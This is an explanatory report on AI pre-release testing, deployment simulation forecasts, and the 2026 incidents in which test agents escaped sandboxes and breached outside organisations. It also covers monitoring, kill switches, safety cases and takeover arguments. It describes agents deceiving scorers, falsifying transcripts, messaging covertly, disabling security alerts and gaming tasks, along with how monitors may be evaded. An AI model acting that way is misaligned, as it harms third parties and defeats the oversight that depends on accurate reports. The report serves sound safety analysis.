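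How the models interpreted the test's aim seems to explain this result. They succeeded 61% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting *prompt injection* (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong aim had strong, opposite effects.

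The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to test results, because even the direction of the error varies. The test had some value for comparing models, because those that scored better on it also tended to do better in use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026).

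A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models may have behaved more safely because of what they had learned about evaluations in training, even though their reasoning never referred to a test. A low rate of mentions is therefore only weak evidence that a model has not recognised the test.

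### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids most artificial cues by starting from what real users wrote. It has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
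4. An AI grader with fixed instructions counts how often each known fault occurs. The researchers freeze these rates as forecasts.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same faults in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying information removed, from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were kinds of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. Each of the last three models wrote replies to conversations from the one before it, which gave 60 forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but registered their predictions and methods for GPT-5.4 before looking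 at the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. It could be compared with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content, whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

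The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases where only the simulation was right. In three of them the fault was extremist content, which no model had produced in response to a Challenging Prompt, so the Challenging Prompts test predicted no change. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur about one time in 16. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release the researchers forecast without knowing the outcome.

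OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale across all 60 forecasts, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Forecasts can score well on these measures without simulation, because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others and mostly remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87 and about the same median error.

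The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the grader's later count of faults. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average. If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time, so the data do not support the hypothesis.

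| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, with an improved simulation, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections to the two comparison forecasts | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts in the first row could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, because nobody on the team had yet seen the outcomes. The team made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues do not treat the last p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. They also disclosed that one of the errors, a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, had favoured their method.

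The averages conceal some large successes and failures. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

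The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a no-change forecast would have missed. But the simulation also predicted that *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, would become much rarer. The rate tripled instead, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Even without calculator hacking, the no-change forecast would have a slightly better average score.

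Williams and colleagues note that for faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting those cases afterwards disadvantages the no-change forecast. A developer can see beforehand which changes the simulation predicts. For eight faults, it forecast a rate at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's actual rate, and five of those eight rates moved in the predicted direction.

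Comparing two simulations is probably safer than comparing a simulation with real use, because errors that affect both simulations partly cancel. The result of 12 correct directions out of 13 came from comparing two simulations.

To find where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. The users' requests were the same, so any gap between the new replies and the original ones had to come from the artificial setting. The setting caused most of the largest errors, including much of the error for calculator hacking, which depends on a working browser. With a perfect setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulated browser more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

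### The detection threshold

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 (0.003%) or higher. After release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found none.

The threshold follows from the sample size and three assumptions. The researchers assumed that the audit would always recognise a new fault that appeared at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new faults, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A fault with an expected count of ten would appear fewer than ten times in 46% of samples by chance. To reduce that to 0.5%, the expected count has to be 20. The threshold is therefore 20 divided by the sample size of 700,000, or 0.00286%.

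By the rule of three, a fault that never occurred in the sample would have a rate below about 0.0004%. The study's threshold is nearly seven times higher because an audit can overlook a fault that appears only a few times. Even that may be too low, since the threshold would be 0.01% if the audit needed 50 examples to recognise a fault. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it retrospectively picked out calculator hacking among simulated replies from GPT-5.1, which was an easy case because the behaviour was unusually common in that model.

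This threshold applies to the audit after release. Before release, the researchers had only about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, and OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Under the audit's assumptions, a sample of that size would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

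These thresholds are far too high for severe failures. If a product writes 100 million replies a day, a fault just below the 0.00286% threshold could occur nearly 2,900 times a day. That might be tolerable for rude replies but not for replies that help someone plan a killing. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30 million conversations, and meeting the audit's standard takes 200 million.

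Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. If the failure occurred only in conversations about poisons, and those made up 1 in 1,000 of the total, then 30,000 of them would be as informative as 30 million ordinary ones. This method requires knowing in advance which conversations are likely to produce failures, so the researchers recommend keeping adversarial tests, in which people or other AI models deliberately try to make the model fail.

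### What past conversations leave out

The old conversations represent what people asked the old model, but users may give a more capable model new kinds of work, much as Ariane 5 ran Ariane 4's software on a trajectory that Ariane 4 had never flown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access to it and built tests from those failures. OpenAI reports that improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

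The study's sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that connects to the models directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The simulation tests only one reply at a time, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so it misses cases where the new model would have taken the conversation in a different direction. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

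Comparing the forecast with the measured rate would not reveal an error that the grader makes in both. If the grader missed half of all lies about tools, both rates would be half the true rate, and the forecast would look accurate. The grader also relies on the model's chain of thought to detect deception, so it will miss more if future models reason less openly.

Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A model that writes software may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the result of each command, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' programming work. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to network services.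 They then showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A stronger model might detect flaws that this judge missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that a model does not detect that it is in a simulation. The measurements for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat support that. But in December, OpenAI wrote that deployment simulation has the same evaluation awareness problem as fixed tests, because inconsistent tool results can reveal that a setting is artificial.

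### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI developed this method, ran the test and wrote the grader's instructions. Registering the forecasts limited how far the team could favour its own method, but an outsider would need OpenAI's private conversations to repeat the whole comparison. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that ChatGPT users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use it to find large differences between models, though its value for other companies' models is untested.

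METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided some outside evidence about ordinary tests when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and concluded that similar behaviour might remain undetected. It also thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. METR's review did not compare forecast rates with rates in use.

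Outsiders may soon be better able to make that comparison. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. If such access included usage records, an outside team could register its own forecasts before a release and score them afterwards.

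## What happened when AI developers tested and released new models

Developers test AI models before release so that mistakes happen where they can do little harm. But in July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents (models that run commands on a computer by themselves) reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

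### The July incident

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a flaw in a piece of software and scores whether the agent can turn it into a working attack. To learn the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters its products use to block hacking. It relied instead on *sandboxes*, sealed environments that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

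According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got out on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in shared internal software. Between 11 and 13 July they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one of its computer clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network.

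Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

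OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The test has 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) have never been solved by any model, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Training had also encouraged the behaviour by sometimes rewarding agents for finishing tasks in ways nobody intended. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the prototype.

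The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. METR believes OpenAI had never built that check.

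OpenAI had used ExploitGym before, but the July test combined a new and unusually persistent model, missing filters and, for some agents, far more reasoning time than any customer gets. Nobody had a record of how that combination behaved, so the test was itself a first run. Its failure harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

### The warnings

Signs had appeared over the previous two months. On 26 May, agents in training reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were scanning the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the shared software. Staff took the software offline, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out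 the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". But the June alarm went off at the time, and staff had traced it to the right test. Incident-response leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating, so they treated each event as a separate security problem. A rule that halted all such runs after any unauthorised internet access, until someone had explained the access, would have applied in May.

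The same shared software let agents leave their sandboxes and communicate, so two barriers that looked separate had a common weakness. OpenAI now argues that each security goal needs several independent controls, and that nobody should assume any control is fully robust.

### Incidents elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, Meta has also reported that a model reached real organisations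 during evaluations, so the problem extends beyond one company's faulty software.

### Pauses and a withheld release

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then allowed the runs to resume case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused *reinforcement learning* on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

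OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI models, which can alert staff. The company estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A real incident soon tested that rule on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds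 A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In the same month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By early December, OpenAI had published safety reports on a later model, GPT-6.2, that included tests of whether agents attack systems outside their assigned task.

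Anthropic has slowed down too. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one advanced model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

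### Separate safeguards for research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different safeguards for the research, internal use and public release stages of a model's life. A review tied to public release would not have covered the July prototype.

During research, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Employees who later use a model internally can give it access to the internet and to the company's code and internal messages. At that stage OpenAI relies more on behavioural tests and live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Safeguards for public release also have to deal with customers who misuse the model.

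A new system called Control Room addresses the failure to stop in September. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output from the model, even if the job does not stop. If Control Room fails, the models stop as well. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this last rule already covered research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest.

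The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring system gives the order. If staff in September had taken their full 30 minutes and then had Control Room to stop the run, it would have ended within about 50 minutes of the breach. Most of that time would have gone on detection and judgement, which a faster switch does not shorten.

### Safety cases

The November process also requires an approved *safety case* for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

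The writer begins with a main claim and breaks it into narrower claims that would together make it true. Each of these needs evidence and a list of the assumptions behind it. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is assessing four such claims at OpenAI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developers' intentions.
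- Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

If similar claims had been made about the July prototype, the first would have been false, because training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The last would have looked fairly strong, because OpenAI found that the agents reasoned very explicitly about deceiving the scorer. But readable reasoning protects people only if someone reads it in time, and OpenAI did not then monitor every run in which models used tools.

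OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called in September for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because complex new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. This makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft maker has measured failure rates for parts and decades of similar designs to draw on, while nobody has comparable figures for the ways a new model might misbehave. The safety cases that OpenAI approved in November therefore probably fall well short of what an aviation regulator would expect of a safety case.

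A safety case can also be wrong. One written in June would have cited the sandboxes as evidence that the agents could not reach outsiders, and a reviewer might well have accepted it. A safety case helps because it puts that assumption in writing. People can then see when an event such as the alarm of 27 June contradicts it, and the test is no longer permitted.

### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded July activity through it. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had not noticed the original activity until July 19. In a separate check on recorded runs, OpenAI found that a reviewing model used in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

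These results matter because a monitor that missed the July incident would be useless, but they are much weaker evidence about the next incident. The engineers built the system knowing what had happened, and they may have unintentionally fitted it to this case. The 700 agents were also not 700 independent tests, since they copied one another and the monitor had to notice only some of them. Counting the replay as one success is safer, and one success by itself supports only the claim that the monitor catches more than 5% of incidents.

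OpenAI would need 59 detections in a row to show with 95% confidence that its monitor catches at least 95% of incidents. The test incidents would have to resemble future ones, and none could have been used to build the monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of current activity and *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to defeat the monitor. These can supply enough test cases, but only for kinds of attack that someone has thought of. Engineers could also reserve some recorded incidents for the final check.

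The replay also could not show how agents would react to the new monitor. Agents that knew about it might have hidden their reasoning or worked more slowly. Nor did the replay test whether staff would act on an alert, which protects people only if they do. Suppose a monitor watches 30,000 agents and raises a false alarm for one in 1,000. Staff would have 30 false alarms to investigate, or 15 hours of work at half an hour each, and might begin to dismiss them. The September incident was therefore the more informative trial, because it was new, happened live, and involved the people as well as the software.

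### What outsiders have checked

Hugging Face itself disclosed the July break-in, and METR confirmed much of the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts. METR did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training or the claims in OpenAI's own report, which it had not seen before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable.

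The accounts also differ on whether the records were accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both may be true if the monitors' logs and METR's transcripts recorded different things. The question matters because inaccurate records would make a replay unreliable.

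OpenAI is the main source for the replay results, the tests of product safeguards on recorded runs and the 35-second limit. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent measurements of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often it did so after a false alert. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings about the July incident.

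Outsiders may soon learn more. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may say how any removal affects its conclusions.

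This is less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access and cannot read internal messages (NPR, reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She argued that talking to employees helps outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Her objection is strong because the warnings before July came from people inside the company.

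### A minimum testing period

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a legislature guarantee time for testing by setting a fixed wait before a developer can use a new model in its own work. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. The developer would save a copy of the model and could use it only for safety testing until the wait ended. It would also file the copy's *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact version, with an auditor, which would prevent it from testing one version and using another.

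The rule would cover models that were substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait and above a minimum level of ability. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named copy early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer copies for testing.

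Anthropic has adopted a narrower version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei has proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days.

How long testers need to wait to find a fault depends on the fault. One that appears at random about once in 30 days of testing has a 37% chance of appearing within 14 days, 86% within 60 days and 95% within 90 days. Testers can find faults sooner by running more copies of the model, except for faults that appear only late in a single long task. annawang expects such faults to make longer waits necessary as models work for longer and in larger groups.

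The main drawback of a waiting period is that researchers must work with an older model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. The delay is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock count this against the proposal, since Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. For someone who mainly wants time to find faults, the small delay is an advantage, because testing would slow progress only slightly. Both conclusions depend on a forecasting model that nobody can yet check against events.

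It is also unclear who would decide that one model is "substantially more capable" than another, and annawang does not specify the penalty for a developer who gets this wrong. Rivals in countries without the rule would not have to wait. A more basic limitation is that the rule permits training and safety testing from the first day, so it would not have prevented the July incident, which happened during a test, or the September one, which happened during training. The waiting period would have to be combined with safeguards for the tests themselves.

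### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that some faults appear only in real use. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded from its trouble with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour. Testing therefore has to be combined with close monitoring in use and the ability to intervene, pause access or return to an earlier version.

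Real use can expose failures that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. In a case OpenAI described in December, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Now that this misunderstanding has happened, anyone can turn it into a test for the next model.

One objection is that each new model may be a new procedure, so the old one's record does not transfer. OpenAI partly conceded this in the same December account, writing that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. The July incident gives the objection some support, because similar size was evidently a poor guide to similar behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that took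 part in the same tests. Both joined the attack, but the prototype drove most of it.

Tests built from past failures, monitoring software and staff who know how to stop a run remain useful when the model changes. But a developer cannot assume that the new model's failure rate resembles the old one's. Gradual release is therefore most convincing when developers restart it with a small group for each model, and when the first failures are likely to be mild. OpenAI considers some failures too consequential to risk in public use, and has other AI agents search for them beforehand.

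### How far the comparison with drugs and rockets holds

An AI developer may replace a model after only a few months of use. Cross and Vesely consider a rocket mature after ten flights, and a drug's safety record can build up over decades because the molecule stays the same. An AI developer gathers data much faster, from millions of conversations a day, so common faults show up quickly. But slow harms and rare faults may not appear before the model is replaced, and the new model may have different ones.

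Running many copies at once also changes the risk. Suppose each agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one gets out is about 1% in a trial with 100 agents and 63% in a run with 10,000. If an agent that gets out can tell the others how, hundreds may follow, as they did in July. The men who received TGN1412 could not pass their reactions to one another. The number of AI agents running together is one of the operating conditions, and a test with a few agents is weak evidence of what would happen with thousands.

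Unlike drugs and rockets, models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The July agents formed a mistaken theory of how their test worked and attacked a real company because of it. More tests of the same kind do not remove this problem, and they may give the next model more examples to learn from.

A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can correct a failure more easily than a doctor, who cannot take back a dose, or an engineer, who cannot recall a rocket after lift-off. The developer can stop every copy of the model within a minute or so and restore an earlier version. This makes cautious trials of AI models much cheaper than cautious trials of rockets. But somebody has to notice the failure first, and in July the victim noticed before the developer did. Stopping the agents did not retrieve the code they had copied. And once a developer has published a model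 for anyone to download, it cannot stop the copies on other people's machines.

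## The argument that some first attempts cannot be rehearsed

OpenAI could investigate the Hugging Face break-in and change its tests because its staff still controlled the computers running the agents. Some AI safety researchers fear that a more capable AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to do either. A *first critical try* is the first time a system operates where nobody could recover from its failure or learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known argument about such tries in 2022.

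### The argument and its restatement

Yudkowsky's reasoning has four premises:

1. At some point, someone will run an AI that could disempower humanity, meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently take control from people if it tried.
2. If it tried and succeeded, nobody could recover, correct the design and try again.
3. Every test before that point takes place where the AI lacks this ability.
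4. An AI may behave differently once it has the ability.

So the AI's good behaviour has to hold the first time people depend on it, and no earlier test can directly confirm that it will.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs, and he thinks that with unlimited retries they would find out within a hundred years which ideas would solve the problem. He expects them to fail because they will have neither the retries nor the time. He also expects some faults to appear only in more capable AIs, including behaving well to deceive testers. If that deception first appears about midway through the sequence of faults, about half of the faults will first arise after AIs have begun to deceive their testers.

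In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its accompanying online material, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the period Before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and the period After. They compare testing an AI in the first period to choosing a country's dictator by letting a colleague play dictator of a small town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

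A developer might try to make a test realistic by convincing an AI in a laboratory that it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the result would be informative only if the developer had a correct theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it becomes more capable. Nobody could test that theory under the conditions it has to predict, when the AI really could seize power. They accept that space probe engineers sometimes succeed in an environment they could not test in, but attribute this to strong predictive theories, which AI researchers lack.

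The book's title leaves out a condition. According to *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic account, the thesis is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" to that claim. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

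### Irrecoverable does not mean likely

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to separate what is special about AI in this argument from what is true of many ordinary actions. He points out that any action that rests on an assumption can be a critical try if it would be disastrous for the assumption to be false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and could not learn from being wrong. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. Likewise, a small experiment near a supervolcano could be irrecoverable if it set off an eruption, but still be reasonable to run if the evidence made an eruption extremely unlikely.

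If a failure must never happen, then by definition it must not happen on the first attempt. A person who never wants to fall ill from bottled water needs the first bottle to be safe, and every later one too. The argument is therefore alarming only when there is some reason to think failure is fairly likely.

Developers can still learn from lesser failures. They might, for example, catch an AI trying to escape their control. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but denies that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of often sliding from the first claim to the second. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide information, so their disagreement is over how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

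People have also carried out difficult procedures correctly the first time, as with the Apollo 11 landing. Carlsmith explains that they usually do this by working in safer settings similar enough to the dangerous one. He thinks much of the worry about AI comes from the separate claim that no safe setting will be similar enough, which needs its own defence.

He also distinguishes actual danger from uncertainty about it. Suppose developers see a 10% chance that an AI is only pretending to be aligned. Their training method may never produce such pretence, in which case they would be safe even without a way to correct it. But they would not know this, so going ahead would still mean accepting what looks to them like a 10% risk of catastrophe.

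Claims about what an AI cannot do carry the same kind of risk as claims about what it will choose to do. If a safety case assumes the AI cannot escape its sandbox, and an escape would be irrecoverable, then running the AI is a critical try for that assumption.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it could take over the world by trying. Carlsmith extends the idea to groups of AI agents and distinguishes four cases, each with its own first critical try.

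| Kind of advantage | What could disempower people | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent acting without help from other AI agents | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | Several agents that are able to work together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seeking power within a short time, without working together | Harder still, because keeping the agents apart is not enough |
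| Long-term correlation | The same over a longer time | Easier than the short-term case, because people have more time to correct each failure |

For this purpose, copies of a model that share a goal and an origin count roughly as one agent, so a thousand copies of one model could hold a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith thinks people should spread power widely and continually improve their defences so that no single agent ever reaches that position. This would be hard if one AI could improve or copy itself very quickly.

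People might prevent a unilateral advantage by having other AIs watch the dangerous one. Defending a network against a superhuman hacker, for instance, may require another superhuman AI. But the guards and the AI they watch could then together have enough power to take over. To avoid this, people could rely more on tools whose properties they can verify, or deny the AIs any private channel for coordinating. Blocking private channels is not easy even with present models, since OpenAI's agents found an unapproved way to exchange messages in July 2026, and Carlsmith expects it to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

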